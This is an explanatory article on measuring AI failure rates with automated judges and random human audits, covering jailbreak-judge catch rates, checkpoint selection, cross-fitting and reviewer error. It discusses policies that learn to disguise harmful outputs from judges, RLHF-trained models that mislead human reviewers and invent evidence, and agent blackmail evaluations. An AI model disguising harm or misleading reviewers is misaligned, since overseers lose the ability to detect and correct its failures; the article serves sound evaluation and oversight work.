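Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Doctors tend to give the definitive examination to patients whose first test was positive, so they rarely discover the cases that the first test missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a scan that flags 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the flagged patients and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the other 400 and find disease in five. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Scaling these results up to all 500 patients gives about 67 cases among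 the flagged patients and 50 among the rest, so the scan caught only an estimated 57% of cases.

In the running example, reviewers who read only the trained policy's 290 flagged outputs make the same mistake. They find 100 harmful outputs and report a failure rate of 1.0% instead of 5%. The judge also appears to catch every harmful output, because nobody has read the 400 harmful outputs it accepted. Before training, the same procedure would have given 4.5%, which is close to the truth. An evaluator who checked it then would have had good reason to trust it, and would now mistake the drop to 1.0% for a real improvement.

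Correcting a success rate for precision has the same limitation. In the earlier notation, where $R$ is the judge's average, $\theta$ the failure rate and $m$ the share of harmful outputs that the judge accepts,

$$R \times \text{precision} = \theta(1-m).$$

The product is the share of outputs that are both harmful and flagged. After training, this is $0.029 \times 0.345 \approx 0.010$. To recover the failure rate, the evaluator would have to divide this share by the catch rate, $1-m$, which they cannot estimate from labels on flagged outputs.

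*Escaping Alignment* audited its judges by labelling samples of responses flagged by Granite, by the HarmBench classifier, by both and by neither. Granite flagged 85% of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged. But 3 of the 96 labelled responses that neither judge flagged were also harmful. There were 3.8 million unflagged responses in total, so that rate implies about 119,000 harmful responses that both judges missed, compared with about 29,000 that at least one flagged. Including the missed responses lowers Granite's catch rate to about 17%.

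Granite flagged 4.4% of responses, and the audit implies that about 3.7% were harmful. The two figures are close only because Granite's many false alarms roughly offset the harm it missed. Multiplying the 4.4% by Granite's precision of 14% removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the missed harm. The resulting estimate of 0.6% is much further from the audit's figure than the uncorrected 4.4%.

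These estimates depend heavily on three labels. Granite's estimated catch rate would have been 36% if the researchers had found one harmful response among the 96, and 85% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers warn of the same instability with an example in which finding one missed case instead of two raises the corrected catch rate from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% received the definitive examination. The 95% intervals for the test's corrected accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time.

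An evaluator who has read every flagged output therefore also needs a reasonably large random sample of the accepted outputs. In the running example after training, a random sample of 200 of the 9,710 accepted outputs would typically include eight harmful ones. Weighted by audit probability, these eight represent about 390 harmful accepted outputs. The estimated failure rate is 4.9%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

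### How widely catch rates vary

Catch rates differ so much between judges that an evaluator cannot reuse a rate measured in another study. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) compared four judges on the same 596 responses, which came from many models and attack methods. Three people labelled each response, and their majority verdict was treated as the truth. About 45% of the responses were harmful. The table's last two columns are calculated from the precision and catch rates that Gao reports.

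| Judge | Precision | Catch rate | Responses flagged | Flagged share × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

All four judges have a precision above 80%, but their catch rates run from 6% to 97%. Depending on the judge, the same responses would give an attack success rate of 3% or 53%. The correction for precision works well for the HarmBench classifier, which rarely misses harm. For the other three, it lowers a figure that was already too low. Gao recommends the correction but notes that it does not help with a low catch rate.

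The comparison probably favors the HarmBench classifier, because the responses came from the dataset its developers built to validate it. The other judges were small general-purpose chat models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better instructions might have raised their catch rates.

Larger judges disagree less, but still considerably. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same instructions and 900 responses from each of two models. The share they classed as harmful compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% for one model and from 0% to 19.9% for the other. The judge that found no harmful compliance still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of responses, because most were clear refusals. The smallest judges put harmful answers in a category meant for evasive ones. Without the three judges that did this most, the highest rate was two to three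 times the lowest.

People also labelled random samples of the flagged and unflagged responses. After weighting to represent the full sets, the labels gave harmful compliance rates of 27% and 28%, higher than the rates from any of the eight judges. The samples were small, so either figure could be off by more than ten percentage points. Still, they suggest that an attack success rate can be too low as well as too high, even without repeated attempts. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses a judge assigns to each category, because the counts show, without any human labels, whether a judge almost never uses one of them.

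Current frontier models also differ in which attacks they judge successful. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five judges from different developers on 6,840 attempts. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of the attempts harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0%, and the other three judges each labeled between 58% and 66%. The study counts an attack as successful only if at least four judges agree. It argues that the judges' biases don't change the differences between the tested models, because the same panel judges every model.

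Attack success rates for two systems may not be comparable even when the same panel judges both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe two systems that both produce harm on 50% of requests. A judge is right on 80% of the outputs from each, but it reports a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because it misses more harm from the first and raises more false alarms on the second. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method.

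### Harm per attempt, per request and in ordinary use

"Attack success rate" usually means one of two quantities, and neither measures harm in ordinary use. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt at request $i$ produces a harmful output. The first quantity, harm per attempt, is the average of $p_i$ over the requests. The second is the chance of harm on at least one of $k$ attempts, which is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ if attempts are independent. Harm in ordinary use is the share of all outputs users receive that are harmful. Each of these three quantities needs its own random audit.

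| Quantity | Random audit that estimates it |
|---|---|
| Harm per attempt | Random outputs from all attempts, flagged or not |
| Harm on at least one of $k$ attempts | Random requests, with all $k$ outputs checked for each |
| Harm in ordinary use | Random outputs from ordinary conversations |

The rate of harm per attempt does not determine how many requests produce harm at least once. In the example with 100 requests, five always produced harm and 95 never did, so 5% of attempts and 5% of requests produced harm. If every request instead had a 5% chance of harm on each attempt, the rate per attempt would still be 5%, but 99.4% of requests would produce harm at least once in 100 attempts.

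The two measures also diverge in Broadwater and Broadwater's data. With five responses per prompt, their judge flagged 7.50% of responses, and 771 prompts had at least one flag. With 150 responses per prompt, it flagged 7.54% of responses, but 1,554 prompts had at least one flag. The model was no less safe in the second run, but each prompt had more chances to produce a flagged response.

Comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts can make one attack look far stronger than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The first method had 392 responses per request to find a success, and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of harm per response would produce at least one harmful response in 392 about 98% of the time, so the reported difference does not show which method is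 better.

A random audit of all stored attempts estimates the share of those attempts that were harmful. If the search on each request stops at the first flag, requests that are flagged early contribute few attempts and those that take longer contribute many. An evaluator who wants the chance that a single attempt succeeds should fix the number of attempts per request in advance, or audit only the first attempt at each request.

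Auditing for harm on at least one attempt takes more labels. One confirmed harmful output is enough to count a request as broken, so reviewers can begin with the flagged outputs. If none of those is harmful, they have to read all the others, because the judge may have missed a failure. In the 100-request example, reading flagged outputs would quickly confirm the five broken requests but could not rule out harm in any of the other 95. Checking a random 20 requests could take up to 2,000 labels and would leave a standard error of more than four points. PPI can use the judge's verdicts here too, provided that each verdict records whether the judge flagged any of a request's outputs and each human label records whether any of them was harmful.

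Measuring the attack success rate in ordinary use requires prompts that come from ordinary use. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that lists of harmful requests often reflect their compilers' arbitrary choices. They examined ten requests about political activities in one widely used list, all of which supposedly broke OpenAI's rules, and found only one where compliance would clearly have done so.

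Harm may also be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose that one ordinary prompt in 1,000 resembles a red team's requests, and that the policy responds harmfully to 5% of those prompts and to no others. One output in 20,000 would then be harmful, and a random audit of 3,000 outputs would have an 86% chance of finding none. Such an audit could still put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, which no number of red-team attempts can do.

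A red team's collection of failures cannot replace a random sample. Testers choose requests that seem likely to work, return to whatever succeeded before and save what the judge flags. Each output's chance of entering the collection is unknown, so the evaluator cannot reweight the collection to represent a population. A hundred confirmed failures could come from a policy that fails half the time or from one that fails once in a million attempts. If the policy has learned to disguise harm from the judge, the collection will also leave out most of the disguised outputs.

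Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof", meaning that it shows that a failure can happen and what it looks like. Confirmed failures can still contribute to an estimate for a stored set of attempts if the evaluator counts them exactly and audits a random sample of all the other outputs in the set. They are less useful for testing a replacement judge, because they include only failures that the old judge could detect. Even if the new judge catches 95% of them, that result doesn't measure how well it catches failures the old judge missed.

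## What happens when audit results are used to choose or train the model?

A random audit gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's failure rate if the developer fixed the policy before anyone saw the labels. But developers often use audit results to decide which version of a model to release or what to train it on next. The policy then depends on the labels, so those same labels no longer give an unbiased estimate of its failure rate.

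### Choosing the checkpoint with the best audit

Training produces a series of *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the policy at different stages. Suppose a developer has 20 of them, all with a true failure rate of 5%, and audits each with its own 400 human labels, so that each estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Each estimate is unbiased, but the lowest of the 20 belongs to whichever checkpoint had the luckiest audit. The smallest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.87 standard errors below zero, so the lowest estimate averages about

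$$5 - 1.87 \times 1.09 \approx 3.0\%,$$

which is 2 points too low. The confidence interval gives no warning. The usual 95% interval lies entirely below 5% whenever reviewers find 13 or fewer harmful outputs. That happens in 6% of audits of a single checkpoint, but the best of 20 audits meets the condition 72% of the time. A developer who audits checkpoints one at a time and releases the first with 13 or fewer harmful outputs has the same 72% chance of finding one within 20 attempts.

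The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, from 1.3 points for five to 2.7 points for 100. It is smaller if the audits share prompts, because checkpoints that fail on the same prompts have correlated estimation errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates, the bias for 20 checkpoints would be about 1.4 points.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects public leaderboards too. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two models shared first place with 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. To estimate the excess, the researchers repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks, ranked the models on it and measured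 how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the result to the full benchmark. When they ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half, correcting for the estimated excess cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The developer can avoid the bias by choosing a checkpoint with the judge and auditing it afterwards. This takes 400 human labels instead of 8,000, and the audit is unbiased because no human label influenced the choice. But the choice may be poor. If some checkpoints had learned to disguise their harm, the judge's failure rates would average 2.9% for them and 6.4% for the others, so the developer would pick one that disguises its harm. A fresh audit would still put its failure rate at 5% on average.

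The developer should also generate new outputs for that audit if the estimate is meant to cover new prompts. The checkpoint was chosen partly because its 10,000 stored outputs happened to include few flagged ones. With 20 identical checkpoints and the judge from before training, the harm rate in the chosen checkpoint's stored outputs would be about 0.3 points below its usual rate.

If the developer audits several checkpoints anyway, wider intervals can account for choosing the best one. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the 20 checkpoints. Each interval then extends 3.02 standard errors either side instead of 1.96, and restoring the original width takes about 2.4 times as many labels. If an audit finds no missed failures, the upper bound from the rule of three doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$. Bonferroni intervals are wider than necessary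 when most checkpoints are clearly worse than the best one. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives an interval that adjusts mainly for the checkpoints close to the best one, and approaches the ordinary interval when one checkpoint is far better than the rest.

Another approach is to use some labels to choose and the rest to evaluate. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for prompts and settings tuned by automatic search. They freeze a shortlist, split a separate set of test items many times, and in each split use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. The weighting makes this less suitable for a developer who will release a single checkpoint. In their main experiments, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 10% more weight, so the result is close to the shortlist's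 average performance.

### Training on the audited outputs

A typical 400-output audit of the trained policy in the running example finds 20 harmful outputs. Suppose the developer trains the policy to respond harmlessly to those 20 prompts, then reruns it on the same 400. Reviewers find no harm, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate. But the failure rate on all other prompts is still 5% if the policy has only memorized the 20 prompts, and has fallen only if the policy has learned something general. The developer needs new prompts to tell which happened, because the policy responds harmlessly to the old ones either way.

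A developer can still train on audit labels once the audit is complete. The estimate remains valid for the policy that wrote the outputs, but the retrained policy needs its own audit.

Auditing the model on new prompts of the same kind may not be enough. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling those in an evaluation of whether a model acting as an agent will do things such as blackmail someone. *Teaching Claude why* reports that such training can cut the blackmail rate significantly without improving results on a separate automated assessment. In a longer account, Anthropic warns that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect while doing little to reduce it in general. A random audit of new dilemmas of this kind would have correctly found a low failure rate, but that rate would no longer have indicated how the model behaved on other prompts.

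### Using the same labels to train and correct a judge

The developer may instead use the audit labels to retrain the judge, which is risky if the same labels are then used to correct the judge's estimate of the failure rate. The audit of 400 outputs contains about 16 missed failures and 8 false alarms. Suppose the retrained judge memorizes the right verdict for each of these but treats all other outputs as before. It now flags $290 + 16 - 8 = 298$ of the 10,000 outputs and agrees with every audit label, so the correction term is zero and the PPI estimate of the failure rate is 3.0%. The judge still misses 384 failures, all of them outside the audit.

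*Cross-fitting* allows every label to serve both purposes. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the $n$ labelled outputs into $K$ groups, or folds, $I_1, \dots, I_K$. For each fold they train a judge $f^{(k)}$ on all the labels outside it, and use the labels inside it to measure that judge's errors. With $N$ unlabelled outputs, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{CF}} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f^{(k)}_i \; + \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j \in I_k}\bigl(Y_j - f^{(k)}_j\bigr).$$

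With 400 labels and ten folds, each judge is trained on 360 labels and tested on the other 40. Neither those 40 nor the unlabelled outputs were used to train it, so its expected error is the same on both, and the estimate is unbiased. *MEC* (2026) calls the problem this solves "double-dipping".

The simpler alternative is to train one judge on half the labels and correct it with the rest. Zrnic and Candès compared the two methods on several problems, including estimating how much of the Amazon rainforest was lost between 2000 and 2015 from satellite images and as few as 319 labels from field visits. Cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than either splitting the labels or using the field labels alone. In the running example, a retrained judge that caught 80% of harmful outputs instead of 20%, with the same false-alarm rate, would raise the savings factor from at most 1.06 to about 2.1.

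The confidence interval also requires that leaving out different labels produces similar judges. Zrnic and Candès note that this is hard to verify for complex models, although their intervals had the right coverage in experiments. The requirement is a particular concern here because there are only 16 examples of the disguise to learn from, and losing two or three could change what a judge learns.

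Cross-fitting does not protect against a policy trained on the same labels. Like PPI, it needs labels from the population under evaluation, and the old labels don't cover a retrained policy's new outputs. Running the new policy on the old prompts doesn't help, because it has trained on prompts from every fold. The developer could train ten policies, each without one fold, but that would estimate the training procedure's average performance rather than the released policy's failure rate. The problem remains if the policy trains only against a judge trained on those labels.

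### Checking version after version against one labelled set

A developer can overfit to a labelled set without training on it, by testing each new version of a model on it and keeping whichever scores better. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this on random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each of 20,000 items a random label and 10,000 random attributes, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new items. They used half of the items for training and the other half, the holdout set, to confirm which attributes were correlated with the label. A classifier that combined 500 confirmed attributes was right on over 63% of the holdout set.

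Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the developer learns from the holdout set. For each question, such as how often a judge is wrong, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training average. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget $B$. When the budget is used up, it stops answering. For $m$ questions, the number of labels that guarantees errors below $\tau$ with probability $1-\beta$ is of order

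$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\Bigl\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\bigl(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\bigr)}\Bigr\}.$$

Because $m$ appears only inside logarithms, the developer can ask a huge number of questions, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

With the constants in the proof, the guarantee requires more than 110 million labels to answer 20 audit questions to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. Drawing a fresh set for each question gives a similar worst-case guarantee with about 670,000 labels in total. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and in their experiment 10,000 holdout items were enough to prevent the overfitting. But they set the threshold at 0.04, so an answer could be off by four percentage points, which is almost the entire failure rate in the running example.

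*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a method designed for competitions, reveals even less. A participant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise sees the old score again. The error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ after $k$ submissions scored on $n$ labels. If the organizer releases every score, an attacker can produce an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ by submitting random answers and taking a majority vote among those that scored above average. Honest participants may cause far less error. The ordinary leaderboard of one real competition had shown little overfitting, and when Blum and Hardt replayed its 1,785 submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same rankings.

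Halving the Ladder's error bound takes roughly eight times as many labels, compared with four times for a fresh sample. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) lowers the factor of eight to between five and six by adding randomness.

Both methods assume that checking a new version against the existing labels requires no new labels. This holds when the developer revises only the judge's instructions, because reviewers have already labelled the outputs. But when the policy changes, reviewers have to read its new outputs, and reading responses to new prompts would be no more work. In that case, a reusable holdout saves labels only if something other than a person can score the new outputs, such as an answer key or an executable test.

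### Has the model changed, or the judge?

Developers who monitor a model over time face a related problem. If the judge's scores fall, either the model has become worse or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell which.

Li's system uses a cheap judge on every output and a stronger judge on a sample. It treats the stronger judge's scores as the truth and raises an alarm when they indicate a drop in quality. In a second process, the current strong judge regularly rescores *anchors*, a fixed set of outputs with human labels. The model under test cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed. Both processes use betting tests. If the anchor alarm comes before the quality alarm, or within a set number of outputs after it, the system identifies the judge as the cause. If only the quality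 alarm sounds, or the anchor alarm comes too late, it identifies the model as the cause.

Li tested this on human-rated chatbot responses and on summaries of online posts. Each stream had 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. The main configuration used 200 anchors and rescored one of them at every fifth output.

| Change | Correct verdict, chatbot responses | Correct verdict, summaries |
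|---|---|---|
| None | 58 of 60 runs | 58 of 60 runs |
| Model became worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| A different version of the judge, more lenient | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions for the judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Stricter instructions, and model became worse | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The last row counts "judge" as the correct verdict, although in those runs the system failed to report a real decline in the model. Li accepts this because a changed judge makes the quality alarm untrustworthy. The system never attributed the lenient judge's effect to the model, partly because higher scores cannot trigger an alarm for falling quality. The results also depend on having enough anchors. In a test with an artificial change in the judge and 50 anchors rescored at every twentieth output, the system wrongly attributed the change to the model in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot responses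 and 58 of 60 on summaries. Using an ordinary significance test instead, repeated after every anchor score, raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of streams with no change.

The method does not detect a policy that adapts to a frozen judge. A frozen judge gives the same verdicts on the same anchors, so the gap does not change. The quality monitor raises no alarm either, because it treats the judge's verdicts as the truth, and a policy that has learned to satisfy the judge appears to improve. Li's central claim still holds, because only a change in the judge can change the verdicts on the anchors, but training the policy raises the judge's miss rate without changing the judge. The table shows this for the running example, with anchors taken from the outputs before training.

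| Running example, frozen judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Wrong verdicts on 200 fixed anchors | about 5 | the same 5 |
| Missed failures in 400 fresh labels | about 2 | about 16 |

If the policy had been trained only against the weaker judge, the stronger judge might detect the decline, but Zhou's experiments suggest that it could miss it too.

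To follow a frozen judge's errors over successive checkpoints, the evaluator needs new labels on random outputs from each one. It helps to count missed failures separately, because in the correction term false alarms partly cancel them and add noise. A betting test can combine labels from all checkpoints. Suppose the evaluator wants to know when missed failures exceed 1% of outputs. An imaginary dollar is multiplied by four each time a label reveals a missed failure and shrinks by 3% each time one doesn't. As long as the rate stays at or below 1%, the dollar has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to $20. If the rate is 4%, as it is after training, the dollar reaches $20 after about 140 labels on average.

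This test remains valid even if the developer retrains the policy in response to earlier labels, because the evaluator draws the output for each bet at random after that training. The test can show that the judge has started to miss more harm, but it can't show which checkpoint to release. A developer who uses it to pick a checkpoint still needs a fresh audit to estimate that checkpoint's failure rate.

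## What if the human labels are wrong too?

The proof that a fresh random audit is unbiased assumes that the reviewers' verdicts are correct. If reviewers make mistakes, PPI still gives an unbiased estimate of the share of outputs they would call harmful if they labelled all of them. That share can differ from the true failure rate, and training a policy against a judge can widen the difference.

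### Where the estimate settles

Let $m_H$ be the share of harmful outputs that reviewers accept, and $a_H$ the share of harmless outputs that they flag. As the audit grows, the PPI estimate converges to

$$\theta_H = \theta(1-m_H) + (1-\theta)\,a_H.$$

This is the formula for the judge's average, with the reviewers' error rates in place of the judge's. If 5% of outputs are harmful and reviewers recognize 70% of them and raise no false alarms, the estimate approaches 3.5% as they label more outputs. Extra labels only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong value. With 400 human labels and no judge, a typical 95% interval runs from 1.7% to 5.3%, which includes the true rate. With 4,000 labels, it runs from 2.9% to 4.1% and no longer includes the true rate.

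A judge that catches harmful outputs reviewers miss doesn't remove the reviewers' errors from the estimate. When the judge flags a harmful output and the reviewer accepts it, the correction term counts the flag as a false alarm and subtracts it.

Reviewers' false alarms matter more as harm becomes rarer. If 0.5% of outputs are harmful, reviewers who recognize 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones would report a failure rate of 1.3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* rechecked 90 of its hired reviewers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful. That may be good enough for a dataset in which 22% of outputs are harmful. But for a policy that fails 0.5% of the time, reviewers who wrongly flagged 5% of harmless outputs would report a failure rate more than ten times the true rate.

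Human labelers may also miss a larger share of failures as policies get safer and failures become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how people check AI output, cites evidence that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets.

### When training fools the reviewers too

The reviewers' miss rate is an average over the harmful outputs that the policy writes, so training can change it just as it changes the judge's. Suppose that reviewers in the running example recognize every blatant output but only 62.5% of the disguised ones. They would find 481 of the 500 harmful outputs before training and 350 of the 500 after. Even a perfectly conducted audit would show the failure rate falling from 4.8% to 3.5%, although the true rate is 5% both times.

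Training is most likely to have this effect when the judge and the reviewers rely on the same signs of quality or safety. A weak judge may accept a lone opening brace, but no reviewer would mistake it for an answer. If a response opens with a refusal, however, a hurried reviewer may also assume that the rest is harmless. Judges often learn to rely on such signs from people, since many developers train them to imitate human verdicts. Zhou cites earlier work in which both people and models trained on human preferences favoured convincing responses over correct ones.

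People and models share errors even when nobody has optimized against either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions, chosen so that both people and models would make mistakes. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model was right 65.3% of the time. The panels were right on about 76% of the questions the model got right, but only 37% of those it got wrong. These raters came from an online pool, so specialists might do better.

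*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment on training and human error. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a policy usually trains against a model that imitates human ratings. The experiment used policies with about 7 billion parameters and two tasks. In one, the policy answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on human verdicts about similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how people checked programs in a pilot study.

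Reviewers then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per output and could consult the story. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Training barely changed the share of correct outputs, but reviewers accepted many more of the wrong ones.

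| Task and source of reward | Change in reviewers' approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reviewers put at least as much effort into the trained policy's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests, but those programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. On the questions, the trained policy argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence.

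This result is much weaker as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The policy saw only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by becoming more persuasive. When they reran the general-preference version with full stories, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. They report that Wen and colleagues consider the limited information a deliberate part of the design.

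The experiment's human results are still useful for an audit. Although only the reviewers had access to the story, the arguments that the policy learned to write to satisfy the reward model also fooled the reviewers. A policy that learns to persuade a judge can therefore also persuade people, at least when the policy has little chance of being right. The effect may be smaller in safety training, where the policy can usually refuse.

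Later studies support the same conclusion but measure misleading language rather than reviewers' mistakes. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating above 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common in a marketplace test. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained a model to argue as a prosecutor before a simulated juror. The model came to use more false information and misrepresentation, particularly when the juror was harder to persuade.

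### What counts as harmful?

Reviewers can disagree without either of them making a mistake. If a response discusses a dangerous procedure but leaves out the quantities, two careful people can read it correctly and still disagree about whether it is harmful. The rubric's rule for such cases determines which failure rate the audit estimates.

*AgentAuditor* (2025) provides human labels for 1,476 records of AI agents' actions under both a strict and a lenient standard. The lenient labels mark 575 records, or 39%, as unsafe. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports that about 10% of the records are ambiguous, meaning that the two labels differ. If the strict standard counts all of those as unsafe, the rate rises to about 49%. The gap comes from the difference in standards, not from labeling errors, so collecting more labels would not close it.

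Automated judges' verdicts depend on the rubric too. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, five judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. The sample overrepresented ambiguous records, so the figures would probably be lower on the full set. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed verdicts. For one judge, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs.

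A random audit corrects for the judge's rubric but not for the reviewers'. If the judge applies a strict standard and the reviewers a lenient one, PPI estimates the lenient failure rate, and the mismatch makes that estimate less precise without biasing it. But changing the reviewers' instructions between two audits can make a policy appear to improve when it has not changed.

Graded labels reduce this problem. For example, anyone who wants to exclude partial compliance can take the five-point labels from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, count only scores of 4 and 5 as harmful, and recalculate the rate.

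### Correcting the reviewers

An evaluator can audit the reviewers in the same way as the judge, by sending a random subset of the audited outputs to experts or to people with more time. Let $G_j$ be the ordinary label on output $j$ and $A_j$ the expert label. With $n$ ordinary labels and $n'$ expert ones, a simple two-stage estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{audit}}(G_j - f_j) + \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{j \in \text{expert}}(A_j - G_j).$$

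In the running example after training, the three sums average 2.9%, 0.6 points and 1.5 points, which add up to the true 5%.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) introduces a more efficient version that predicts the expert's label from the ordinary labels and other information. In three simulated scenarios where about 43% of items were positive, treating the combined label of two ordinary reviewers as the truth produced 95% intervals that contained the true share only 82%, 57% and 43% of the time. The two-stage method restored coverage to 94% or 95%. Compared with using the expert labels alone, it reduced the typical error by 19% and 12% in the first two scenarios, but only 1% in the hardest, where ordinary labels were poor and expert ones scarce.

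Suppose the evaluator in the running example has ordinary labels for 400 outputs, sends 100 of those outputs to infallible experts and ignores the exploited judge. The standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the 100 expert labels alone. Matching that precision with expert labels alone would take about 207 of them, so the ordinary labels are worth buying if an expert label costs at least four times as much. But there is a 22% chance that the 100 outputs sent to experts include none of the failures the reviewers missed. The estimate would then stay near 3.5%, with an interval that is too narrow.

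Asking more ordinary reviewers is cheaper but may not help. If each reviewer independently recognized 70% of harmful outputs, a majority of three would recognize 78%, and the estimate would converge to 3.9%. If all of them missed the same 30%, it would stay at 3.5%. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) describes a method that uses several imperfect labels per item and needs no perfect ones, but it depends on assumptions that random sampling cannot guarantee.

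Experts also shouldn't review only the outputs on which reviewers disagree, because they would never see the failures that fooled every reviewer. Chew and Williams recommend auditing disagreements more heavily while giving every other output some known chance of expert review. The experts' own errors still carry over into this method's estimate. If experts recognize 90% of the harmful outputs, the estimate settles at 4.5%.

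AI assistance could make human review cheaper, but it can also make reviewers' errors more like the model's. Shi and colleagues compared unassisted panels with panels that saw a model's candidate answers and reasons. On questions the model got wrong, unassisted panels were 37% accurate and assisted panels were 21% accurate, although overall accuracy was almost the same. Assisted panels also recognized fewer unsafe agent plans (81%, compared with 90% for unassisted panels). Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the differences.

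Showing reviewers both sides of an argument looks more promising. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two AI models. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A conversation with a single AI adviser did not improve accuracy.

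Reviewers should at least label outputs before they see the judge's verdict. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted. If reviewers in the running example caught the same share of the judge's errors and otherwise accepted its verdicts, the correction term would average 0.9 points instead of 2.1, and the PPI estimate of the failure rate would be 3.8%.

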